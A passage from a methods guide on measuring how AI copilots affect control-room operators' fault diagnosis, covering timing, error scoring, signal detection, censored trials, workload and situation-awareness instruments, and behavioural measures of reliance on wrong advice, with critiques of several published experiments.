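The choice of starting event matters most when a copilot warns operators before any alarm sounds. Suppose a fault begins at 0 seconds, the copilot gives a warning at 60, and the first alarm sounds at 180. Suppose also that operators state the right cause at 360 seconds on average without the copilot and at 270 seconds with it.

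| Clock starts at | Without AI | With AI | Apparent effect of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault onset | 360 s | 270 s | 25% less time |
| First alarm | 180 s | 90 s | 50% less time |
| First warning or alarm the operator sees | 180 s | 210 s | 17% more time |

All three rows describe the same trials. Operators with the copilot found the cause 90 seconds sooner, which is the result that matters for the reactor, although a supplier would probably prefer to cite the 50% figure. These operators also took longer to find the cause after learning of the problem, perhaps because they had few symptoms to reason from at 60 seconds.

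Fault onset is the best starting point for measuring diagnosis time in the main result. If timing starts at the first alarm, an operator who acts on an early warning may prevent the alarm and leave the trial without a starting time. An analyst might then drop one of the copilot's best results.

The deadline also needs to fall at the same time after the fault in every arm. If the hazard calculation allows eight minutes after the first alarm, the experimenter can run the fault with nobody at the controls and note when that alarm sounds. If it sounds at 180 seconds, the deadline is 660 seconds after the fault. The time from the first warning or alarm to the diagnosis is still worth reporting as a secondary measure, because it helps show whether people reason faster or only start sooner.

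### Recording a diagnosis

Operators can say what they think is wrong, choose it from a menu or reveal it through their actions.

A spoken report suits a control room, where operators already tell supervisors and field staff what they have found. But a remark like "it could be the valve" may be a diagnosis or a passing thought. Two raters should score the recordings separately against a written key, without knowing which experimental arm each came from. Someone may first have to edit out remarks that mention the copilot.

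Having operators choose the cause from a menu gives an exact diagnosis time and needs no raters. But the menu also suggests causes they might not have considered and lets them guess. This probably helps unaided operators more than those whose copilot has already named a cause, so a menu could hide part of the copilot's benefit. If choosing an answer ends the trial, the time also depends on how sure operators like to be before answering.

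Researchers can infer a diagnosis from an operator's actions without interrupting the operator. Amazu and colleagues used valve and switch movements to time their participants' responses. However, an operator might open the right valve without having diagnosed the fault, either because the copilot recommended it or after trying several others. Another might know the cause but wait for a colleague in the field to confirm it before acting.

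Most copilot trials need more than one record of a diagnosis. Operators can phone a scripted supervisor as soon as they have a diagnosis they would act on, then write down the cause at the end of the run. The action log separately records what they did in response.

The plan also needs a rule for people who change their minds. Suppose an operator names the cooling valve at two minutes, switches to excess feed at three after wrong advice, and returns to the valve at six. The diagnosis time should be six minutes, when the operator settles on the right cause. Otherwise, someone who listed five possible causes in the first minute would be credited with a very fast diagnosis. The two-minute answer is still worth keeping because it shows that the advice displaced a correct diagnosis.

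### Kinds of error

A single trial can contain several errors, and the analyst should record each one separately:

| Error | Definition | Example with the stuck cooling valve |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong cause | The operator commits to a cause that is not in the key | Names excess feed |
| Missed fault | The operator reports no fault before the deadline | Acknowledges the alarms and carries on |
| Wrong action | The operator does something that cannot help or makes things worse | Closes the cooling valve further |
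| Right action too late | The operator applies the remedy after the deadline | Opens the bypass just before the trip |
| Plant consequence | The plant reaches a state that the operator should have prevented | The reactor trips |

An operator who misidentifies the cause but takes the right action may have been lucky or copied a recommendation. A correct diagnosis followed by the wrong action suggests a problem with training or procedures, which a better diagnosis would not fix.

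Plant consequences matter most to the company, but they measure diagnosis imprecisely because an error-tolerant plant may recover after a wrong diagnosis and a fast fault may trip the plant despite a correct one. If the experimenter ranks consequences from 1 (safe) to 5 (severe damage), the ranks show only which outcomes are worse, not by how much. Two runs ranked 1 and 5 have the same average as two runs ranked 3 but are not equivalent to them, so it is better to report how many runs reached each level than to average the ranks.

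Partial credit causes a similar problem. Adhitya and colleagues gave half a point for a wrong cause in the right area of the plant, so two near misses count as much as one correct diagnosis. A copilot trial should report the share of fully correct diagnoses, because an operator who repairs the wrong pump has not fixed the fault. Partial credit may still be reasonable for measuring what students know.

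### Sensitivity and response bias

An operator who treats every disturbance as a fault will never miss one, so a low rate of missed faults is not always a good sign. Signal detection theory separates *sensitivity*, how well an operator can tell whether there is a fault, from *response bias*, how readily the operator reports one. Measuring the two separately requires some trials with no fault. The hit rate, H, is the share of fault trials in which the operator reports a fault. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of fault-free trials in which the operator reports one.

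Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give these formulas for sensitivity (d′) and bias (c):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] ÷ 2

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person cannot tell the situations apart. A negative c means the person leans towards answering yes, and a positive c means they lean towards answering no.

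The separation is clean only if the strength of the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in both kinds of trial, which yes-or-no answers cannot confirm. Some researchers prefer A′, which does not assume normal curves, though it has critics too. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect performance. When H is at least as large as F:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

Ragsdale, Lew and colleagues (2012), in *Fault Diagnosis with Multi-State Alarms in a Nuclear Power Control Simulator*, used A′ to compare two kinds of alarm. Sixty students at the University of Idaho controlled a simple simulated water system while watching a second screen for two nuclear-plant faults, a steam line break and a ruptured steam generator tube. In each of 40 rounds, an alarm message appeared for the steam line, and the student chose whether to acknowledge it. Acknowledging it brought up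 the indicators needed to diagnose the fault. The same sequence followed for the tube. Each fault was present in half the rounds, and when both were present, the tube's indicators could mislead.

The two-state alarm showed "OK" or "Alarm", and "Alarm" was right half the time. The three-state alarm added "Warning", which was right 10% of the time, while its "Alarm" was right 90% of the time. Each of the two faults had one of these alarm types, and the researchers randomly assigned students to the four possible combinations. They analysed the second of two half-hour sessions.

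| Task | A′, two-state alarm | A′, three-state alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising true alarms for the steam line break | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Diagnosing the steam line break | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Diagnosing the tube rupture | 0.66 | 0.76 |

The large difference in recognising true alarms was almost inevitable. True and false two-state "Alarms" looked the same, so students could not tell them apart before acknowledging them. With the three-state version, a student who acknowledged every "Alarm" and ignored every "Warning" would have had a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. That gives a d′ of 2.56, no bias and an A′ of 0.94, close to the students' 0.92.

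The diagnosis results are better evidence of a benefit, because students with either alarm could consult the indicators. Three-state alarms also helped when the tube's indicators could mislead, probably because the alarm's wording gave students another clue. A copilot's confidence figure might help in the same way, but only if it is as accurate as these alarms were.

Three-state alarms also made students more reluctant to report a fault. For the steam line break, bias rose from 0.30 to 0.76 on a scale from −1 (strongly towards yes) to 1 (strongly towards no). The paper describes the change for the tube rupture in two opposite ways, but on its own scale that change was also towards no. Students tended to ignore a "Warning". One in ten warnings was real, so a student who ignored them all would have missed 2 of the 20 real faults, which a plant could hardly accept for a ruptured steam generator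 tube.

Bias in the experiment may not match bias at work, because people learn how often to expect faults, and real faults are far rarer than the experiment's one round in two. Differences in sensitivity are more likely to carry over.

The same method can measure whether operators recognise wrong advice. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2025) proposes it for people who have to detect errors in an AI's output. A hit is then a rejection of wrong advice, and a false alarm is a rejection of right advice. In an invented example, a plant adds a caution label to its copilot, and rejections rise from 60% to 80% of wrong diagnoses and from 10% to 25% of right ones. Sensitivity (d′) barely changes, from 1.53 to 1.52, while the criterion (c) falls from 0.51 to −0.08. The label has made operators more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad.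 If 100 of 2,000 diagnoses are wrong, operators will catch 20 more errors and reject 285 more correct diagnoses.

With few trials, a hit or false-alarm rate is more likely to be 0 or 1, where z is infinite. One remedy Stanislaw and Todorov describe is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. An operator who rejects all 4 wrong diagnoses and none of 12 right ones then has a hit rate of 0.90, a false-alarm rate of 0.04 and a d′ of about 3. With only one or two wrong-advice trials per person, an individual d′ means very little. The analyst can pool operators' trials before calculating the rates, but only if the operators have similar sensitivity and bias.

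These formulas apply to a choice between two situations. When a fault has a dozen possible causes, the analyst can use them to score whether the operator noticed a fault or rejected wrong advice, and separately score the cause the operator named.

### Trials that end without the right diagnosis

Some operators will not find the cause before the time limit. In a *censored trial* of this kind, the experimenter knows only that the right diagnosis would have taken longer than the limit. Leaving these trials out can make a harmful copilot look good, as in this invented experiment with a 600-second limit:

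| Result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis within 600 seconds | 8 of 10 people | 5 of 10 people |
| Average time among those who were right | 300 s | 200 s |
| Restricted mean time to a right diagnosis | 360 s | 400 s |

Among those who succeed, the AI arm looks 100 seconds faster. But three more people failed in that arm, and if they were the slower ones, their absence alone could have lowered the average. The *restricted mean* keeps everyone in the calculation by counting each failure as the full 600 seconds:

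Without AI: (8 × 300 + 2 × 600) ÷ 10 = 360 seconds

With AI: (5 × 200 + 5 × 600) ÷ 10 = 400 seconds

Out of the 600 seconds, people with the AI therefore spent an average of 40 seconds longer without the right diagnosis.

A *survival curve*, which medical researchers use to plot the share of patients still alive, shows how this difference builds up. Here it plots the share of operators who still lack the right diagnosis. For simplicity, suppose that everyone who succeeds does so at the average time. Without AI, the curve stays at 100% until 300 seconds and then drops to 20%. With AI, it drops to 50% at 200 seconds and stays there.

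*Vignette for survRM2 package*, a guide to statistical software, defines the restricted mean as the area under this curve up to the limit τ:

restricted mean = ∫₀^τ S(t) dt

S(t) is the share without the right diagnosis at time t. The area under S(t) is 300 × 1 + 300 × 0.2 = 360 without AI and 200 × 1 + 400 × 0.5 = 400 with AI. These match the averages above.

Because the curves cross, the limit affects which arm looks better. With a limit of 400 seconds, the restricted means would be 320 seconds without AI and 300 with it, so the AI would appear to help. The two means would be equal at a limit of about 467 seconds. An experimenter who chose the limit after seeing the data could make either arm look better. A hazard ratio, a common way to compare survival curves, would also mislead here because it treats one arm's advantage as constant over time.

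In the restricted mean, a failure counts as only 10 seconds worse than a correct diagnosis at 590 seconds, although the failure might destroy the reactor. Studies must therefore also report the share of people who diagnosed the fault correctly in time. But with 10 people per arm, a difference between 8 and 5 correct diagnoses could easily be chance (p = 0.35).

If every trial runs to the limit, simple averaging is enough. When a trial stops early for an unrelated reason, such as a simulator crash, the Kaplan–Meier method uses that person's data up to the crash. The method produces a curve that estimates the share of people who have not yet made the right diagnosis. At each right diagnosis, the analyst multiplies the curve's current value by the fraction of people still in the trial who did not succeed at that moment. Suppose one of 10 people succeeds at 200 seconds, the simulator crashes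 for another at 250, and another succeeds at 300. The curve falls to 90% at 200 seconds. Eight people are still in the trial just before 300 seconds, so the curve then falls to 90% × 7/8, or about 79%.

Censoring a trial works only if the interruption is unrelated to how well the operator was doing. If the operator fails to prevent a trip or gives a wrong final answer, the analyst should count the trial as a failure, with no correct diagnosis up to the time limit. If an operator confidently names the wrong cause at 90 seconds and stops looking, censoring the trial at that point would assume that the operator was as likely as anyone else to find the right cause later.

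### The Early Warning experiment

Adhitya and colleagues tested Early Warning, a tool that predicted which alarms would sound and when, so that operators could start looking for the cause sooner. The tool did not diagnose the cause itself. The 61 participants were chemical-engineering students, all but five in the later years of an undergraduate degree.

The simulated plant was a depropanizer, a distillation unit that separates propane and similar hydrocarbons from heavier ones. It had 23 measured variables, eight of them with alarms. The researchers simulated six faults beforehand and replayed the readings, so participants could watch the plant but not control it. When participants were ready, they chose one of nine causes from a menu, and their choice ended the scenario.

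Every participant worked both with and without the predictions, in random order. Each condition had three tasks. The first was unscored practice, but the researchers didn't tell participants this, so that they would take it seriously. Of the other two tasks, one involved a fault with few alarms and the other a fault with more. There were 122 scored diagnoses in each condition. The researchers told participants that speed and accuracy both mattered.

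| Measure | With Early Warning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to submit a diagnosis | 124 s | 144 s |
| Median time | 101 s | 126 s |
| Average accuracy score, from 0 to 1 | 0.648 | 0.701 |
| Accuracy of the 21 highest scorers | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Accuracy of the 20 lowest scorers | 0.29 | 0.46 |

Adhitya and colleagues concluded that Early Warning made diagnosis quicker but not more accurate. They sensibly explained that participants received the same information in both conditions, only sooner with Early Warning.

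The gain in speed is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The reported p-value of 0.033 appears to come from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. For the fault in which the unit lost its feed, 16 of 31 participants were right with predictions and 16 of 30 without. A two-sided test would give a p-value close to 1 for that comparison, but the paper reports 0.548, which suggests a one-sided test. If the test on time was also one-sided, the two-sided value would be about 0.07. However, the researchers compared the conditions as if different people had taken part in each, which usually makes a test too cautious.

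Much of the time saved with predictions may come from their appearing before the alarms. When a pump degraded, the first prediction appeared at 10 seconds and the first alarm at 24. Participants submitted a diagnosis 153 seconds after the scenario started with predictions and 174 seconds after it started without them, a difference of 21 seconds. From the first prediction or alarm they could see, they took 143 and 150 seconds respectively, a difference of only 7 seconds.

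The measured time also includes wrong answers, so the experiment shows that participants answered sooner, but not that they found the right cause sooner. Accuracy did not fall significantly (p = 0.174), but a 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a loss of about 0.16 to a gain of about 0.05, so a worthwhile gain in speed could have come with a serious loss of accuracy.

The results for the lowest scorers add to this concern. They averaged only 0.29 on the four scored faults with predictions, and random picks from the menu would average 0.19. But the researchers grouped participants by the same scores they then compared. The highest scorers had lost at most half a point out of four, so their accuracy could hardly differ between conditions. A stronger test would group people by a separate measure of skill taken beforehand.

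The practice tasks may have affected the results too. Both the task with predictions and the one without produced the same alarms as a fault that some participants later had to diagnose, so each condition may have had an advantage on one fault. A practice fault with a pattern of alarms different from those of the test faults would avoid this.

About 77% of participants found the predictions helpful. This suggests that people would use the tool, but it can't replace the accuracy scores.

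### Reporting time and error together

Studies should report diagnosis time and error together for every arm. A copilot may speed up decisions by helping people reason or by persuading them to stop checking, and researchers can't tell which from time alone. A useful minimum would include the shares of people who were right, wrong, or had given no answer by the deadline, plus the restricted mean time to a correct diagnosis. Studies can then add the average time among people who were right as a descriptive statistic.

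Results are easiest to interpret when speed and accuracy both improve. In *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) describe such a result from a test in which 32 graduate students used decision support for nuclear plants. Errors and decision time each fell by 25%, and accuracy rose by 18%. If speed improves but accuracy falls, the plant's managers have to decide how many wrong diagnoses they would accept for the time saved, and that depends on the hazard.

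Adhitya and colleagues suggest letting participants control the plant and measuring how long it stays in an abnormal state, since both slow and wrong diagnoses would lengthen that time. This would be a good addition, but an operator can sometimes restore normal readings while the fault remains, so the experimenter still needs to record the cause the participant states.

Several common faults in scoring can spoil an otherwise careful trial:

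- Analysts treat a fast wrong answer as a fast diagnosis. A wrong answer at 60 seconds should count as a failure, however quickly it came.
- They remove the slowest people as outliers. Adhitya and colleagues dropped six unusually slow times, four with predictions and two without. Slow diagnoses are often the dangerous ones, and a restricted mean can include them without letting a few extreme values dominate.
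- They fill missing values with zero. Amazu and colleagues did this for six accuracy values, on a measure of error where zero meant a perfect adjustment. Missing data therefore became perfect performance. It is safer to leave the values missing, say how many there are, and check whether plausible alternatives would change the conclusion.
- They grade people only against the rest of the sample. In two of their scenarios, Amazu and colleagues classed the fastest quarter as "optimal" and everyone slower than the median as "poor". Half the participants would be poor even if all of them had recovered the plant with minutes to spare. A deadline based on the hazard avoids this, and it lets a later trial use the same standard.

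## Measuring workload, situation awareness and reliance

Two operators may reach the same correct diagnosis equally quickly, one after checking the coolant flow and the other after reading only the copilot's message. Time and error don't distinguish them, but the second operator would probably have accepted a wrong message just as quickly. Measures of workload, situation awareness and reliance can reveal this difference. They also help explain why a copilot helped or harmed performance, and may indicate a risk of failures that did not occur in the tested scenarios. They cannot replace time and error, because a copilot could do well on some of them by keeping operators relaxed and confident even when they are wrong.

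### Rating workload with NASA-TLX

The most widely used workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). Hart and Staveland's *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* describes the research behind it, including ratings from 16 experiments. After a run, the operator rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, usually from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number always means a heavier load.

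The raw score is the average of the six ratings. For the weighted score, the operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times the operator picks a scale is its weight:

weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) ÷ 15

Here are one operator's invented answers after an alarm flood:

| Scale | Rating | Weight |
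|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 |
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 |

The raw score is 340 ÷ 6, or about 57, and the weighted score is 1,110 ÷ 15, or 74. The gap comes largely from physical demand, which lowers the raw score although it hardly matters in a control room. The experimenter should choose the scoring method in advance and use it in every arm. Raw scores are safer for comparing arms, because a weighted score can change with the weights if operators repeat the 15 comparisons after each run, as they did in the simulated-flight experiment *Effects of MRI-Navigated Intermittent Theta Burst Stimulation on Task Performance, Subjective Workload*.

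NASA-TLX easily separates light work from heavy work. *MATB for assessing different mental workload levels*, a review of 19 articles on the family of cockpit-like tasks that includes OpenMATB, reports average scores of 25.3 for easy versions and 62.8 for hard ones. The difference between two experimental arms that face the same alarm flood will usually be much smaller.

The questionnaire's main weakness in an alarm flood is that one rating has to cover the whole run. An operator who coped for seven minutes and was overwhelmed for one may give a moderate rating, even if they missed the decisive alarm in that one minute. Braarud and Pignoni (2023), in *Behavioral Indicators*, say that the nature of excessive workload in control rooms is hard to determine with any existing technique, and they propose watching behaviour instead. In a copilot trial, the experimenter could log unanswered phone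 calls and how long new alarms go unread.

### Testing what the operator knows

Operators cannot reliably rate their own situation awareness, because they do not know which readings they have missed. Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) tests it instead. The experimenter freezes the simulation without warning, blanks the displays and asks the operators what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For the stuck cooling valve, the experimenter might ask whether the reactor temperature is rising, whether the cooling system is removing enough heat, and which variable will trip the reactor first if nobody acts. The experimenter then scores the answers against the simulator's records.

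*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines the findings of 14 systematic reviews and calls SAGAT the current gold standard. It recommends at least two or three freezes per run, with none in the first three minutes and three to six minutes between freezes. Each freeze should include about 10 to 15 questions and last no more than two minutes.

A short alarm flood leaves little time for SAGAT freezes. The cooling-valve scenario lasts nine minutes from the fault to the trip, so freezes at three and six minutes would fit, but a third would coincide with the trip. Two freezes would also give the operator up to four extra minutes to think about the fault. Starting the run with a period of normal operation makes room for more freezes but doesn't remove the extra thinking time. It is better to use SAGAT in separate runs and leave the runs that measure diagnosis time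 uninterrupted.

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) keeps the simulation running and the displays visible. A researcher playing a supervisor can phone the operator, check whether it is a good time for a question, then ask it and time the answer. A quick, correct answer suggests that the operator already knew it or knew where to look. But operators can postpone the question until they are less busy, so the experimenter learns least about the busiest minutes. Moens and colleagues report that SPAM worsened performance or workload in 6 of 15 studies that checked for this, while none of 11 studies found such an effect for SAGAT.

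Both methods can also point the operator to the fault. If the supervisor asks about coolant flow, an operator who was about to blame excess feed may check the coolant and find the stuck valve. Questions asked before the diagnosis should cover several parts of the plant but leave out the reading that identifies the fault.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a self-rating that people complete after the run. In its short form, they rate the demand on their attention (D), the attention they could supply (S) and their understanding of the situation (U), usually from 1 to 7:

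SART score = U − (D − S)

If an operator rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4, the SART score is 3. If the same operator rates demand at 3 when using a copilot and leaves the other ratings unchanged, the score doubles to 6, even though the operator reports understanding no more than before. SART is therefore a poor way to find out whether a copilot that reduces work also reduces awareness.

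| Instrument | When the operator answers | Sample item | Weakness in a short flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA-TLX | After the run | "How much time pressure did you feel?" | Hides brief overload |
| SAGAT | During a freeze, with blank displays | Which variable will trip the reactor first if nobody acts? | Few freezes fit, and each gives time to think |
| SPAM | While the plant keeps running | Is the reactor temperature rising or falling? | Takes time from the fault, or the operator postpones it |
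| SART | After the run | How well did you understand the situation? | Reflects confidence, workload and the outcome |

### Agreement with performance

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared how often SAGAT and SPAM detected differences in awareness that researchers expected. Moens and colleagues report rates of 85.5% for SAGAT, across 152 studies, and 64% for SPAM. SAGAT's rate rises to 94% in the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure. Most of the evidence for SAGAT comes from reviews by Endsley, who devised it, although those reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Scores on SART, a self-rating scale, mostly show no significant correlation with either method. Moens and colleagues add that people who succeed at a task may rate their awareness too highly afterwards.

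A measure that detects differences in awareness may still predict performance poorly. Bakdash (2021) pooled 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of only 0.26 between awareness and performance. Awareness therefore accounts for about 7% (0.26²) of the variation in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly range from −0.15 to 0.60. A more recent meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), describes the association with task performance as moderate.

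Some earlier estimates were probably too high. *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) criticises a synthesis by Endsley that used statistical significance to select and score results. Selecting results this way favours large correlations, because small ones are less likely to be significant.

A weak correlation between situation awareness and correct diagnosis is not surprising, because an operator can know every reading and still draw the wrong conclusion, or can understand little and follow good advice. A copilot team should therefore never cite an awareness score as evidence of better diagnosis. A fall in awareness among operators who received correct advice still deserves attention, because they may be out of the loop.

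### Eyes, heart rate and skin

Sensors can record throughout a flood without interrupting anyone. Eye trackers record where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. Pupils widen with mental effort, but also with emotion and in dim light. Wearable devices record heart rate and skin conductance. Skin conductance rises as people sweat and is a sign of arousal.

People can look at a display without understanding it, so eye tracking does not measure situation awareness directly. Moens and colleagues describe a review in which 10 studies compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, and only four found a significant correlation. The time people spent looking at something indicated awareness better than blinks or pupil size did. *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load* (2017) reports fewer blinks during visually demanding tasks, so a copilot that read its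 advice aloud might increase blinking without making the work any easier.

Heart rate is hard to use in a short trial because it needs time to settle, and it can be ambiguous. In two of three display studies that Moens and colleagues discuss, heart rates were higher with the displays associated with better awareness. If a copilot lowers heart rate, the operator could be calmer or less engaged.

In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested several signals together. The 41 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, worked in the formaldehyde-plant simulator, 20 without AI support and 21 with it. Each faced three scenarios: a failed pressure controller, a failed nitrogen supply and a failed temperature controller.

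| Signal | With AI support | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil diameter | Smaller | 0.003 |
| Pulse rate | Lower, not significantly | 0.148 |
| Skin temperature | No significant difference | 0.633 |
| Skin conductance | Lower in two scenarios, higher in the third; none significant | 0.29 to 0.47 |

Mietkiewicz and colleagues overstate the pupil result when they call it strong evidence of lower cognitive load. The degrees of freedom in their analysis imply that they treated 91 runs as independent, although at most 41 people produced them. If we assume that a person's runs correlate at 0.5, a rough correction raises the p-value to between 0.02 and 0.04. Holm's method for four signals requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125.

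The effect also looks smaller than the listed averages suggest. The group averages differ by about 0.27 (presumably millimetres), and the paper describes them as adjusted for each person's baseline. But the test statistics imply an adjusted difference of only about 0.1, so the listed averages are probably unadjusted.

Even a solid result would not show why the pupils were smaller. The AI group had an extra panel on its screen, and pupils shrink when people look at something brighter. The baseline was recorded before the first critical alarm, so it would not correct for this if participants looked at the panel more after the alarm. If the smaller pupils did reflect lower effort, the AI may have made the problem easier, or people may have relied on it too much and stopped checking its advice, and the signals alone cannot distinguish the two.

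Combining physiological signals may help measure situation awareness. Shen (2026), in *Multimodal approach to situation awareness classification using physiological sensors*, used such signals from 31 people on a cockpit-like task to predict whether their answers during freezes would show high or low awareness. The models beat simple guessing rules when predicting awareness of what was happening and what it meant, but did not reliably do so for awareness of what would happen next. Brain activity recorded from the scalp was the most useful signal. For an ordinary copilot trial, eye tracking is the most worthwhile of these methods, mainly because it can show whether the operator looked at the reading that contradicts the advice.

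### Defining reliance by what people do

Asking operators whether they trust the copilot doesn't show what they do with its advice. In the second Montreal experiment, for example, reported trust fell while most students still failed to reject the wrong diagnosis. Reliance is easier to judge from three behavioural measures:

- The share of right advice followed shows how much of the copilot's benefit operators accept.
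- The share of wrong advice followed measures over-reliance.
- The share of needed checks made before acting shows whether operators tested the advice.

Analysts should not merge the first two into a single rate of agreement. In this invented example, operators at two plants each receive 200 diagnoses, 10 of them wrong:

| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 171 of 190 (90%) | 163 of 190 (86%) |
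| Wrong advice followed | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Overall agreement | 172 of 200 (86%) | 172 of 200 (86%) |

Overall agreement with the copilot is identical across the plants, but operators at plant B accept nearly all of its wrong advice. Wrong advice is so rare that accepting it barely affects the total. As a copilot becomes more accurate, over-reliance therefore becomes harder to detect from overall agreement.

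Experimenters also have to compare the share of wrong advice followed with how often unaided operators make the same error. If 20% of unaided operators blame excess feed for the stuck valve, and 90% do so after wrong advice, the advice accounts for about 70 of the 90 percentage points.

To measure how thoroughly an operator checks the copilot's diagnosis, the experimenter lists the readings that would confirm or rule it out, then counts how many the operator consults between the copilot's message and the first action. An operator who needs both feed flow and coolant flow but opens only feed flow has made half the checks. The experimenter can get this count from logs if the operator has to open each reading, but needs eye tracking or the operator's spoken comments if the readings are always on screen.

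Experiments need a separate measure of how operators respond when the copilot is silent. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, by Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), distinguishes compliance, acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance in a narrower sense, holding back when it does not. An operator might question every diagnosis from the copilot yet assume all is well when it is silent. The time until the operator begins an independent search shows whether this is happening.

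### The AutoCAMS experiments

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides an early model for measuring whether people check an aid's diagnosis. In AutoCAMS, a spacecraft life-support simulator, participants had to click on a reading to see it for 10 seconds, so the log recorded what each person had opened before ordering a repair. The researchers had worked out beforehand which readings, and sometimes which test actions, each diagnosis required.

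The first experiment had 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid. The others had an aid that gave only a diagnosis, one that also recommended actions, or one that carried out the actions once the student agreed. The researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it. The aid then diagnosed 18 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis.

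Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) followed its wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 1 misdiagnosed the same fault. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis was 43% with the aid that only diagnosed, 50% with the one that recommended actions and 36% with the most automated one, but with groups of 14 these differences could easily be due to chance.

Of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to discover the error, so missed checks cannot explain most of these mistakes. While the aid was reliable, students had made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average. The students who rejected the wrong diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had before, while those who accepted it did not. Manzey and colleagues suspected that some students were looking at the readings without taking them in. But the students who rejected the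 diagnosis may have spent longer because they had already noticed that a reading looked wrong.

The second experiment tested this with 88 students, all using the most automated aid. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final, wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had checked and seen. They also varied how many correct diagnoses came before the wrong one, and whether the aid had made an error at the start of the session.

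| Experience before the final wrong diagnosis | Followed it after 5 correct diagnoses | Followed it after 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier error | 6 of 22 (27%) | 3 of 22 (14%) |
| One earlier error | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 (9%) |

An earlier error by the aid reduced the overall rate from 20.5% to 4.5%. The paper's test gives a p-value below 0.03, and an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.049. Seeing the aid fail probably makes people more careful, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The number of correct diagnoses beforehand had no significant effect, but a session of a few hours cannot reproduce months of reliable service.

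Six of the 11 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis had skipped necessary checks. The other five had made every check, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which fitted the diagnosis, when the actual flow was much lower. This supports the idea that people can look at a reading without taking it in, although the students might have seen the right value and remembered it wrongly after making their decision. Only one student reported the contradictory readings correctly and followed the aid anyway.

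Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed wrong advice had made every necessary check, so counting checks would have missed those 16. A copilot trial should also ask operators what the important readings were.

Students' trust in the aid fell sharply after an early error and recovered slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but their rate of checking stayed high. Students who had seen the early error made 97.4% of the necessary checks, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. A trust questionnaire would not have shown this lasting change in behaviour.

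It is unclear how far these results carry over to an alarm flood. In two earlier studies with the same kind of task, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, so no single rate can safely be used to predict what will happen in a plant. In the 2014 alarm experiments, with 256 participants, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was true. This benefit remained when checking took more work, but adding another task affected it. Checking behaviour in a calm trial may therefore be a poor guide to behaviour in a flood. The AutoCAMS method still needs to be tested with working operators who face many alarms at once.

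### A minimal set for a short flood

A trial that lasts 10 minutes cannot include every instrument. The following set leaves the flood uninterrupted and needs only a few minutes of questions:

| Order | Measure | Reason for the timing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the run | One rating of trust in the copilot, among questions about other equipment | Captures trust before the operator sees the outcome |
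| 2. During the run | Logs of advice, readings opened, stated diagnosis and actions | Takes none of the operator's time |
| 3. At the end, with displays blank | The cause, in writing | Comes before any question that could suggest an answer |
| 4. Immediately afterwards | Three or four questions about the decisive readings and what would happen next | Memory of the readings fades quickly |
| 5. Next | The six NASA-TLX ratings, scored raw | Describes the run while it is still fresh |
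| 6. Last | Trust again, then a short interview and the true cause | Feedback can no longer affect the ratings |

Operators in the arms without AI skip only the questions about the copilot. The questions in step 4 cannot replace SAGAT, because a single set at the end misses changes during the run and the outcome may influence the answers. A team with time for extra runs should add freezes to them. It could also stop a few wrong-advice runs at the first action, as Manzey and colleagues did, to learn what operators had seen before the plant's response showed that they were wrong.

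If even this is too much, experimenters should drop the trust ratings and keep the logs. The logs are also the easiest measure to continue after the copilot is installed, when its errors are no longer scripted.

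## What control-room experiments have found

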